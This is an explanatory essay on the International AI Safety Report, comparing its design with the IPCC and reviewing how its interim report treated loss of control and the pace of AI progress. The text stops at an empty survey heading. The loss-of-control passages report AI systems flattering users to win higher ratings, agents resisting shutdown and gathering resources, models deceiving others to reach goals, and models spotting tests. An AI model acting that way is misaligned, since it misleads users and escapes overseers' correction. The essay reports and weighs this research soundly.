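# The International AI Safety Report: how governments commissioned a scientific assessment of advanced AI, and what they did with it

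## What a scientific assessment for governments is, and how the climate panel does it

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI that governments commissioned in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and a secretariat in the UK government supports the independent experts who write it. They published an interim report in May 2024, a full report in January 2025, two shorter Key Updates in October and November 2025, and a second full report in February 2026. Experts disagree sharply about some of the topics it covers, especially whether people could lose control of AI systems and how fast AI will improve. Governments have to decide whether to spend money on AI safety now or wait for better evidence.

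A scientific assessment for governments is an evidence synthesis, which reviews existing research and adds none of its own. Its writers find the relevant studies on a question, judge how good each one is, compare the results, and state what the whole body of work supports and how firmly. The best-known producer of such assessments is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) named the IPCC as the inspiration for the new series.

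The difficulty of a scientific assessment depends on the literature it reviews. *Summary for Policymakers*, the short front section of the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, puts global warming between 1850–1900 and 2011–2020 at 1.09°C, with a 90% interval from 0.95°C to 1.20°C. Observations with adequate global coverage go back to 1850, and scientists can compare them with traces of much older climates and with computer models. When several independent kinds of evidence agree, the assessor's main task is to state the shared conclusion precisely.

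Assessors of AI have much less evidence to work with. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second full report that evidence on AI's risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess, while the systems change quickly. They reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Newer models have already passed that figure. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so testers can miss a dangerous ability before release. The gravest scenarios have no past cases from which to calculate a rate, so assessors have to rely on laboratory experiments, theories of how things might go wrong and expert opinion, which competent people weigh differently.

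The difference is one of degree, because climate scientists also have to write about events that have not happened in the modern record, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. The IPCC has rules for doing this.

### Four terms

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as chatbots that write text, produce images and work on computer code. The Report leaves out programs built for a single task, such as reading X-rays.

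The 2025 report defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The interim report defines it differently. Bengio, Clare and their co-authors class loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, and treat it separately from deliberate harm that people do with AI.

Timelines are expectations about how soon AI will reach given levels of ability. Bengio and colleagues think that progress through 2030 could plausibly slow if data or energy runs short, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. Someone who expects progress to speed up will think there is far less time to gather evidence than someone who expects it to slow, even if they agree on every study published so far.

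An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. The UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and some of its staff serve in the Report's secretariat.

### How the IPCC makes a report

An IPCC report begins with an outline drafted at a meeting of nominated experts. The member governments, meeting as the Panel, then decide whether to go ahead and agree on the scope, schedule and budget. The IPCC's written procedures describe this step and those that follow (IPCC, 2013).

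Governments and accredited observer organisations then nominate experts, and the Bureau of each working group, its elected leadership, selects the authors. The Bureau may also pick people known through their publications. The three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and adaptation to them, and ways of limiting it. Each Bureau has to aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of men and women, a mixture of newcomers and people with experience of the process, and normally two or more authors from developing countries. For the Sixth Assessment Report, published between 2021 and 2023, the IPCC (2024) counts 743 experts selected from about 2,827 nominations; they volunteer their time. For the Seventh, now in preparation, the IPCC (2025) had 3,771 nominees and appointed 664 people from 111 countries, 51% of them from developing countries and countries with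 economies in transition.

The authors write a first draft, mainly from peer-reviewed work. Under the panel's procedures, they are to identify differing views that have significant scientific or technical support and give the arguments for each. Experts then review the draft, normally for eight weeks, and anyone with relevant expertise can register to comment. Next, experts and governments both review a second draft and the first version of the summary for policymakers, and each government sends back one combined set of comments. Governments then comment in writing once more, on the summary alone.

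Authors must give a written answer to every comment on the first two drafts. Separate review editors, usually two to four per chapter, check that the authors have dealt with the substantive comments, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and answers once the report is out. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on the Sixth Assessment. The physical science report alone received 78,007, of which 3,158 came in the final government round.

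In the last stage, government delegates meet with the authors and endorse each document in one of three ways. They "approve" the summary for policymakers after discussing it line by line until they agree. They "accept" the full report, declaring that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view without discussing each line, and its cover must state that governments have not approved it in detail. They "adopt" the Synthesis Report, which brings together the findings of a whole cycle, after discussing it section by section.

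All the governments present must agree on every line of a summary. According to Live Science's *How are IPCC reports written?*, the chapter authors can veto any text they consider inaccurate. A government can therefore keep out a sentence that the scientists think is correct, but it cannot add one that they think is wrong.

The cycle then starts again, with assessment reports appearing every five to seven years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN fails to agree on climate science report* (2026).

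### The likelihood and confidence scales

Readers interpret words like "likely" differently, so the IPCC gives its authors calibrated language, a set of fixed terms with stated meanings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales, which the 2021 summary also uses. One of them, the likelihood scale, translates words into probabilities.

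| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | at least 99% |
| Very likely | at least 90% |
| Likely | at least 66% |
| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | at most 33% |
| Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

Authors may add "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The bands overlap, so an outcome that is "very likely" is also "likely", and their edges are deliberately fuzzy. The probabilities can come from statistics, models or a formal survey of experts. Authors must not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know, a rule that matters a good deal in any field with thin evidence.

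Confidence is a separate judgement about how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, and authors express it as very low, low, medium, high or very high. The two ratings do not strictly determine the confidence level, so two teams could reasonably choose levels one step apart for the same pair of ratings. Under the guidance, authors should not treat confidence as a probability.

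Authors rate only some findings on these scales. When evidence is robust and agreement is high, they give a confidence level or a probability. When only one of these holds, they do so if they can. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only "limited evidence" and "low agreement". When the processes behind a quantity are poorly known, they explain what governs it and assign no confidence level. A statement about AI escaping human control would probably get this kind of treatment, with a description of the dispute instead of a number.

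The 2021 summary applies the scales to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries warm water northwards. Allan and colleagues state that this circulation is very likely to weaken during the century, meaning a probability of at least 90%. They also assess the chance of an abrupt collapse, which nobody has observed in modern times: "There is medium confidence that there will not be an abrupt collapse before 2100."

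That commits them to a claim with a date on it, which events could refute. It also means they judged the evidence and the agreement among scientists to be middling, and must show in the underlying chapters how they reached that judgement. They have not committed to any odds, so "medium" does not mean a 50% chance of collapse. The guidance generally reserves likelihood terms for findings held with high confidence or better. They also warn in the same passage that low-likelihood outcomes of this sort belong in any risk assessment, and that a collapse would very likely cause abrupt shifts in regional weather. They treat the probability of a collapse separately from the probability of its consequences, as the guidance advises.

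Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to report the tails of a distribution, since an improbable outcome can matter most if the damage would be large or irreversible. The panel does this for sea level. Under very high emissions, it gives a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, but adds, with low confidence, that it cannot rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, or to stay anchored to the figures in the last report. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts.

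Readers may not take all this in. The guidance cites evidence that people interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how severe the potential harm is. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, a commentary on the Fifth Assessment, expresses doubt that the calibrated terms always make things much clearer.

### What the procedure costs, and what it buys

The most obvious drawback of this process is that it is slow. The panel's 2021 physical science report could use only papers that journals had accepted by 31 January of that year. That cutoff is tolerable when the subject is ocean temperatures, but it would severely limit an assessment of a technology that changes within months.

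Governments can take even longer to agree on a timetable. The Seventh Assessment began in July 2023, and they have yet to settle when its three main reports will appear. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes the sixth failed attempt, in Addis Ababa in October 2026. One group of countries wants all three reports ready for the "global stocktake", a formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation afterwards. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) gives the case for delay, which is that meeting the stocktake would squeeze the work into less than three years and put a political calendar ahead of the science. Under the four schedules being discussed, the last report would appear between September 2028 and July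 2029. On 4 December 2026, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 and put off the timetable to a meeting in March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

This deadlock is unusual, though it is always possible in a body that works by consensus. Governments agreed on the work plans for the two previous cycles with little difficulty, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*. The Seventh Assessment began four months before the Bletchley summit and still has no publication date. In that time, the AI series has produced an interim report, two full reports and two updates. Those documents are much smaller, and governments comment on the drafts but don't have to approve them.

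Another drawback is that governments bargain over the text. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, describes the final stage as the last chance to shape the text and notes that sentences from the summary reappear in ministers' speeches and international negotiations. Delegates therefore fight over them. During approval of the Sixth Assessment's Synthesis Report, Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected and the line was dropped, according to a journalist's account in EcoWatch, *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

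Wording that every government must accept tends towards caution, but it can still be strong. The 2021 summary, which governments approved line by line, calls it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Where the evidence is overwhelming, the rules allow authors to state a finding as fact, and a delegate who wants to soften it has to persuade the scientists in the room. Caution is probably more harmful where the evidence is contestable.

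In return, governments have accepted the text. The IPCC (2024) says their endorsement marks the report as "a definitive assessment" and underpins its authority. A minister who disputes a finding in a later negotiation is disputing a sentence that the minister's own delegation could have blocked. Governments argued over the Seventh Assessment's timetable at six meetings, which suggests that they take the assessment seriously. The International AI Safety Report has no such endorsement. Its 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

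## How the report was commissioned and organised after Bletchley, 2023 to 2024

Proposals for an IPCC for AI were circulating months before the Bletchley summit. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (July 2023) set out a possible "Commission on Frontier AI", a body of experts who would assess questions such as how regulation affects innovation and how to manage abilities that people could use for good or harm. It would have followed the example of the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, and of the scientists who study ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol.

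Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, published a better-known version in the Financial Times two weeks before the summit. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), they argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of AI and needed one before they regulated it. They proposed an International Panel on AI Safety, led by computer scientists "rather than political appointees or diplomats". The panel would not do its own research or propose policies. Their comparison with the IPCC was selective, because diplomats go through the IPCC's summaries line by line.

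The two men and five co-authors published a fuller outline, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), through the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, on 27 October. They wanted the panel to estimate when AI would reach particular milestones, stay out of regulation, and have funding stable enough to protect its analysis. They also wanted it to respect companies' intellectual property so that developers would feel able to share detailed information. One of the co-authors was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, so two of the seven ran companies whose models the panel would have assessed. The proposal left for further discussion how to pay for the panel and how to keep it out of political fights.

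By then Rishi Sunak, the UK prime minister, had taken up the idea. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), delivered on 26 October, he cited the IPCC and said he would propose a global panel of experts, nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, to publish a "State of AI Science" report. He also announced a government institute to test AI models. He said the UK would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He therefore treated the lack of knowledge as a reason both to fund research and to hold off on legislation.

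His officials had meanwhile written their own assessment, *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit. It defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. It acknowledged that some experts thought certain risks were overstated, but it concentrated on the evidence for risks. In the introduction, the UK government said it believed more research was necessary and that the paper would explain why. Eight outside experts reviewed the paper, and four of them later worked on the independent assessment: Bengio, and Paul Christiano, John McDermid and Arvind Narayanan, who became senior advisers to the interim report.

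### What governments agreed to

On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and support an international research network. They left each country free to choose its own policies. The Declaration does not mention a report or an expert panel, although a UK press release later presented the Report as part of the Declaration.

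The mandate came the next day in a separate document, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). In this statement, the UK, as chair of the summit, recorded that the countries represented had "agreed to support the development" of an independent report on frontier AI. The countries listed are those in the Declaration, plus Mexico. Bengio would chair the work, and the UK would provide the secretariat. The contributors would summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for further research, without recommending policy or regulation. They would publish the report before the next summit. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak added that every country had committed to nominate experts and that the UN Secretary-General supported the plan.

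The commitment was modest. The statement covers only one report and contains no promise to help pay for it, endorse its findings or respond to them.

Governments put off the harder questions. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants discussed giving companies' voluntary commitments legal force, requiring proof that a model is safe before anyone deploys it, and letting governments test models early in training. They agreed to return to these ideas at later summits. A smaller group went further on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, not including China, along with the EU and ten companies. All the governments could accept a literature review, partly because it required so little of them.

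### Who does what

The UK government published the rules for the first report on 1 February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures. The "State of the Science" report was renamed the same day.

The chair holds most of the power, with the final say on the scope, the choice of writers, and the content down to the wording. The procedures contain no rule for choosing or replacing a chair, and the UK government appointed him. "I commissioned Professor Bengio to produce this report," said Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, in the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024), the press release for the interim report.

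The chair appoints a writing group to draft the text and a group of senior advisers to guide and support the writers. The names of both groups' members are public. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), lists 16 writers, including the lead writer, Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center. The scientific lead was Sören Mindermann of Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio works. Most of the writers came from organisations based in the United States, and none from an institution in Africa or Latin America. The procedures ask for a breadth of views and, "where relevant", a diversity of backgrounds, but do not include the IPCC's aim of having authors from developing countries in each team.

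Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country at the summit nominates one member, as do the EU and the UN, which gave the panel 32 members in 2024. Some were officials, including one from the US Department of Commerce and the UK's chief scientific adviser. China nominated Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony. The panel must meet at least twice during the preparation of each report, with Bengio chairing, and its members comment on drafts. The UK government's announcement of the panel, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, quoted Bengio as promising that the Bletchley countries would "all have a hand" in the writing, but the rules give them only an advisory role.

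If panel members disagree, the chair and secretariat try to bring them to a consensus, and if that fails, the chair decides. Members then see a near-final version and can have their remaining objections printed in a footnote or an appendix, as one member did in 2024. This process makes it hard for a government to hold up publication and lets a minority state its objections without weakening the main text.

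The secretariat had two parts in 2024, one in the UK's AI Safety Institute and one at Mila. Its staff recruit the writers on the chair's behalf and advise him on whom to choose and how to make the text suitable for a policy audience. They also form and convene the panel, collate its comments and coordinate the edits that follow. This work is administrative, but the staff see every comment and can influence the final text.

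The interim report's summary says that its independent experts "collectively had full discretion over its content", and *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the claim almost unchanged. The claim makes most sense as a statement about governments, none of which could dictate or strike out a sentence. The phrase "full discretion" does not appear in the procedures, which give the final decision to the chair, Bengio, so he could overrule writers who disagreed with him.

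The procedures require the Report to be neutral on policy. That rule probably made it easier for countries with very different laws to take part, but it is difficult to follow when writing about danger. The interim report concludes, on precautionary grounds, that building consensus is urgent and that the risks call for resources to study and address them. It names no particular law or budget, so this conclusion may technically comply with the rule, but a government would still read it as advice to spend money.

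### The comparison with the climate panel

UK officials described the procedures as inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. Both the report and IPCC assessments review existing research and involve people nominated by governments, but they differ in what those people do and who controls the text.

| Feature | IPCC | The Report, as set up in 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Standing UN body since 1988 | Statement by the chair of a summit, covering one report |
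| Who nominates | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and elected Bureaus select them | Governments nominate advisers, and the chair appoints the writers |
| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the full report | The chair |
| Comments on drafts | Authors answer each comment in writing, and the IPCC publishes the exchange | The secretariat collates the panel's comments, with no duty to publish them |
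| Cycle | Five to seven years | Two publications planned for 2024 |
| Uncertainty language | Fixed terms for likelihood and confidence | No fixed terms; writers must state where and why experts disagree |
| Who pays | Member governments, mainly through a trust fund; authors volunteer | The UK government, which funds the secretariat and a contract with Mila |

The missing scales matter for the most disputed topics. In an IPCC report, "unlikely" means a probability of at most 33%. Bengio's team could use the same word without an agreed meaning, and two readers could infer different odds. But the instruction to explain why experts disagree suits a young field, where a minister may learn more from a description of the dispute than from a probability that few people would trust.

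The mandates also differ in purpose. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), the IPCC's founders asked it for recommendations and for elements of a possible climate convention. Each of its six assessments was closely tied to high-level climate policy. Bengio's team had no treaty negotiation to write for, and the Report's natural audience was the next summit, whose hosts could set their own agenda.

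The Report is arguably organised more like a UN committee on radiation than like the IPCC. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, describe how governments supply this committee with data, commission its reports and review the drafts, but do not approve them. The UN General Assembly then passes resolutions acknowledging the reports, which helps legitimise them. Pouget and colleagues think the model works partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids questions of economic benefit. AI research is not stable and is tied to economic interests, and no comparable assembly acknowledges the Report.

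### What it cost

The UK government's contract with Mila for the interim report and the first full report was worth £200,000 before tax, according to a government procurement notice. Officials awarded it without a competition, on the grounds that only Mila could supply the services.

The next edition cost more. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set aside £720,000 for an outside organisation to find, employ and pay technical writers, designers, proofreaders and others (*International Resource*, 2025). In May 2025 the UK government again awarded the contract directly to Mila, with work due to run from June to the following March.

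The two contracts total £920,000. This is a minimum for the Report's cost up to early 2026, since it excludes the cost of the secretariat's civil servants and the panel's time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request put the department's spending on the two-day Bletchley summit, which gave rise to the Report, at £27.7 million, about thirty times the value of the two contracts.

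### How independent the writers were

Bengio has said it was important to him that the UK agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists. The procedures gave them that independence on the main point, since no minister could veto a finding. The interim report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it, the chair, or any individual contributor.

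Government nominees influenced the report's content but did not control it. Panel members nominated by governments, some of them serving officials, commented on the drafts, and the chair was free to accept their suggestions. In the press release for the interim report, Zeng said that his major suggestions had been included. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official web page for the first full report, therefore overstates the report's independence when it says there was "no industry or government influence over the content".

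According to the same web page, the chair and the panel agreed on the procedures, but Pouget and colleagues write that the UK "unilaterally established" them. The government published the procedures on the day it announced the panel, which fits their account better, although nominees may have seen a draft beforehand. They object to the UK writing the rules but do not accuse it of interfering with the findings.

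The UK government could influence the assessment without editing its text. It chose the chair and had decided on a narrow study of frontier risks before any panel existed. It also placed the secretariat in its AI Safety Institute, which had an interest in the outcome because a report that found the risks trivial would have weakened the case for the institute's budget. The institute was also a reviewer, listed in the interim report's acknowledgements with four other UK-based organisations that gave comments and feedback. The government published the report under Crown copyright, with a departmental research number.

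None of this shows that the institute distorted a conclusion, but outsiders cannot easily check. A sceptic can trace how a sentence in an IPCC report changed and who asked for the change. The Report's procedures call for an open process, subject to government confidentiality, but do not require anyone to release the comments on drafts. Publishing them would have taken little effort and removed much of the suspicion.

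The report's independence from governments also made it dependent on one person, Bengio. He chose the writers, chaired the panel that advised him and settled its disputes, and his institute held the contract for the work. He was not neutral on AI risk, as he had signed the 2023 statement Sunak quoted in his October speech, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He did appoint people with different views, including Narayanan, a well-known critic of predictions of AI catastrophe. But that balance depended on the chair's good judgement, and the next chair might not keep it.

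A panel run by all the governments might have produced a blander text. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that the IPCC's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. Participants in the workshop behind the paper expected an AI equivalent to face similar pressure, because developers have commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the dangers of their systems. In the Report's early years, the greater worry was probably that its sponsors had an interest in taking those dangers seriously, but a panel of all the governments would also have brought in an interest in playing them down.

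### What policy researchers wanted to change

Pouget and colleagues wrote their assessment after a workshop that Carnegie and the Oxford Martin School held in July 2024. They called the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI, but thought its design was too limited to last. It covered only general-purpose AI, which left out systems such as facial recognition that already had large effects. It also covered only risks, though many governments cared at least as much about benefits. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. The writers relied on published sources, so they could not use companies' confidential data, which includes much of the best evidence about their newest models. Suleyman and his co-authors had wanted their panel to receive that kind of information.

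Some of these faults are hard to fix together. Adding countries and topics would win political support, but it would slow the work and give governments more to disagree about. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two processes. The UN, which was then moving towards a scientific panel of its own, would run a broad one in which governments helped shape the text, as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would continue to write a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year. Pouget and colleagues thought independence especially valuable for forecasts and scenarios, which governments could easily politicise if they helped draft them. By that reasoning, having governments approve the text would do the most damage to the chapters on loss of control and the pace of progress.

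They did not think the UK should host the Report permanently, and they compared three possible replacements. A network of national AI safety institutes would have ready access to technical knowledge, but it represented a small group of friendly and mostly wealthy countries that did not include China. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich states, had long produced annual expert reports, but it too would struggle to include China as an equal. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, scored well on independence and breadth but often raised money project by project. A later review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), found that many researchers wanted the Report to continue, and cited an Oxford Martin School recommendation that safety institutes around the world produce it together.

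Governments had not chosen any of these by the time the first full report appeared. In January 2025 the UK government said it would keep providing the secretariat until countries agreed on a long-term home, and that Bengio would remain chair for the rest of the year.

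## The interim report of May 2024 and how it stated disagreement

The UK government published the interim report, titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, on 17 May 2024, four days before the second summit opened in Seoul. Bengio's team produced it in about six months. Most of the 75 experts it credits did not draft it, but sat on the Expert Advisory Panel or were among the 26 senior advisers. In a closing note, Bengio calls the collaboration "extremely rapid" and admits that many important issues got little or no coverage.

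He also explains that he kept company representatives out to avoid conflicts of interest. This was only partly possible, because Japan had nominated Sony's chief technology officer to the panel and the writers had to cite research that AI companies publish on their own models. In the reference list, the writers put an asterisk beside any work published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half its authors working at one. For the next edition, Bengio invited companies and civil society groups to send in evidence.

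The writers set out six criteria for a good source. It should make an original contribution, engage thoroughly with the existing literature, discuss objections in good faith, describe its methods and critically examine the choice of them, state its limitations, and have been influential among scientists. They left out peer review because the field was moving too fast. This let them use very recent work, such as the first item in their reference list, a preprint from the same month as the report. But it also meant they had to check more than 800 references themselves, whereas journal reviewers do this for most of the IPCC's sources. The influence criterion fits badly with the use of new preprints, since a paper a few weeks old has had no time to influence anyone. Bengio wrote that the next report should in some cases be more explicit about how convincing a study is, given its methods.

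### Loss of control

Section 4.2.3 discusses loss of control in about three pages. The interim report defines it differently from the 2025 report, as a group of possible future scenarios in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, "even if it becomes clear they are causing harm". Agents are general-purpose AI systems that act in the world on their own, plan ahead and pursue goals. The interim report says a lack of control is not harmful in itself but makes various harms much more likely.

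The interim report describes broad agreement that AI systems known in May 2024 posed no significant risk of this kind, because they were not capable enough. The dispute was about future systems, so all the evidence was indirect.

The interim report concluded that nobody knew whether AI systems would become easier or harder to control. In training, developers reward a model for meeting a measurable objective, and the model can learn to meet it in a way they did not intend. Chatbots, for instance, had learned to shift their stated opinions towards the user's, regardless of the truth, because users then rated them more highly. Researchers had observed that this kind of gaming can become more common as systems improve, since a more capable system can find more ways to reach an objective. But some of the more capable recent models had been easier to control, thanks to better tools for training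 and oversight.

The interim report also covers mathematical results about idealised agents that pursue a goal and plan well. Many such agents would resist interference, gather resources and avoid being turned off, because these things help with almost any goal. As a toy example, suppose an agent can bring about ten end states, one of which is being switched off. If its goal ranks them at random, being switched off comes first one time in ten, so nine goals out of ten give the agent a reason to avoid it. With a hundred end states, that share rises to ninety-nine in a hundred.

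The weak point in most of this research is the assumption of a random ranking. Developers have a lot of influence over the goals a model learns in training. If they can train a system to accept being switched off, it hardly matters how many other goals would have led it to resist. The interim report raises this objection itself, and cites philosophical work by J. D. Gallow suggesting that even a random goal does not imply all of the feared behaviours. It finds only weak support for such behaviour under more realistic conditions, from one mathematical result and some early experiments. It also cites case studies in which AI systems learned, without being prompted, to give others false beliefs because this helped them reach a goal.

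A third argument is that competition may push companies and governments to hand over more decisions to AI, and that people who come to rely on it will find it harder to oversee. Some people had also said they wanted to build uncontrolled agents. The interim report lists abilities that would raise the risk disproportionately if AI systems had them, such as exploiting software flaws, persuading people, automating AI research, and copying themselves and adapting without help. All were limited at the time.

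Even an irreversible loss of control would not necessarily be catastrophic, according to the interim report. Computer viruses have spread in large numbers for decades and nobody can fully get rid of them, yet the internet still works. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because viruses do not plan around the people trying to remove them, and the report's catastrophic scenarios depend on agents that do.

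The interim report sums up expert opinion in one sentence. Some experts think loss of control is implausible, others think it is likely, and some consider it a low-likelihood risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe. The first and third views overlap, since a researcher who puts the chance at 1% could fairly belong to either camp, depending on whether they think 1% is small enough to ignore. The sentence also gives no timeframe, so "likely" could mean within this decade or within the next two centuries.

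The interim report says the dispute over loss of control is hard to settle because there is no agreed method for assessing how likely it is, or when AI will have the relevant abilities. The executive summary adds that views on this and other emerging risks often differ because people have different expectations about how much society will do to limit the risks, how well those efforts will work, and how fast AI will advance. Two experts could therefore agree on every technical point and still give very different probabilities, because one expects governments to act and the other does not. The lower estimate would then assume government action, so it would not be a reason for governments to do nothing.

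They also say that if the risk turns out to be large, dealing with it could require fundamental progress on technical problems. It was unclear whether that would take many years of preparation, so a government that waited for the experts to agree might start too late.

### The pace of progress

On the pace of progress, the interim report states that experts "variously support the possibility" of AI advancing slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly (section 2.4). This is a very weak statement, because a careful person could support the possibility of all three. The executive summary is more specific about only one side. It states that some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". Someone who gives a slowdown a 90% chance can also think extremely rapid progress is possible, so part of the disagreement may not exist.

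The interim report traces most of the dispute to whether scaling and refining existing methods will be enough or AI needs new breakthroughs. It gives the growth rates behind recent advances: the computing power used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, the amount of training data 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of the algorithms 1.5- to 3-fold. If these trends held, by the end of 2026 developers would be training some models with 40 to 100 times the computing power of the largest models published in 2023, and using it 3 to 20 times more efficiently. Together, these gains would amount to an effective increase in computing power of 120 to 2,000 times.

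Those who expected this to work could point to scaling laws, which describe how a model's measured accuracy in predicting the next word of a text improves with its size, data and computing power. Scores on broad tests had risen along with that accuracy. Researchers had also found better ways to use a finished model, which raised GPT-4's score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, from 42.5% to 84.3%. People in this camp thought that much more computing power, and perhaps some moderate new ideas, could produce AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks.

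The sceptics argued that such scores overstated what the models understood. In their view, systems built on deep learning, the dominant method of training large neural networks, lacked basic components of intelligence: reasoning about causes, abstracting from a few examples, common sense, and a flexible model of how the world works. They argued that more computing power would not supply these, and that if AI needed a major breakthrough, human-level performance could be many years away, because such breakthroughs are rare and unpredictable. The interim report also notes that scaling laws are patterns in past data, that no mathematical guarantee says they will continue, and that nobody could reliably foresee when a particular ability would appear.

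It was also unclear whether the scaling itself could continue. The largest companies had enough cash to fund training runs 100 to 1,000 times the size of their latest ones. But good text on the internet might start to run short by 2030, new chip factories take three to five years to build, and data centres were beginning to strain electricity grids. One company had just bought a data centre with enough power for a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-4's. At the recent rate of growth, that would be enough for only a few more years.

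The interim report does take a limited position here, judging that more resources and better algorithms are both likely to bring further advances. It repeats that no agreed method exists for predicting the pace. It also says the two camps "are not necessarily incompatible", since models could still be weak at reasoning while improving at it from one generation to the next. This account is more useful than its account of loss of control, because readers can learn from it what evidence to watch for. The sceptics would look right if scaling continued and the listed weaknesses persisted.

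### What "some experts" leaves out

Phrases like "some experts" show that a view exists but not how many people hold it. For example, two groups of ten experts could give the same three estimates of the probability of a disaster, but in different proportions. In the first group, one expert says 0.1%, eight say 3% and one says 60%. In the second, four say 0.1%, two say 3% and four say 60%.

| | Say 0.1% | Say 3% | Say 60% | Median | Mean |
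|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1 | 8 | 1 | 3% | 8.4% |
| Second group | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3% | 24.6% |

The report's sentence about loss of control describes both groups correctly, since each includes some experts who find the disaster implausible, others who think it likely, and some who see a small chance that deserves attention. But the first group mostly agrees that the risk is small, with one dissenter on each side, while the second is deeply split and its average estimate is almost three times as high. A minister could reasonably spend quite different sums depending on which group gave the advice.

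The median is 3% for both, so a reader needs the spread, meaning roughly how many experts are in each camp.

The interim report does indicate elsewhere how widely a view is held. Its chapter on jobs states that economists consider scenarios of mass automation and collapsing demand for labour "relatively fringe", which tells a reader where most of the profession stood without giving a number. The pages on loss of control give no such indication for the three camps.

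The references identify some of the experts. For the view that there had been little progress towards the kind of AI others feared, the report cites a 2021 paper by Melanie Mitchell and a 2018 paper by Gary Marcus. Both came out before ChatGPT, so neither could respond to the advances that had led governments to commission the report. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a 2023 paper, is the main citation for the opposing view and the only one for the view that scaling could lead to human-level AI. Its authors include Bengio, four of the report's senior advisers and its scientific lead. Experts writing about their own field will cite themselves, and the paper had other prominent authors. Even so, the report cited a more recent case for worrying about loss of control, written partly by its own contributors, than for doubting it.

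### What surveys had found

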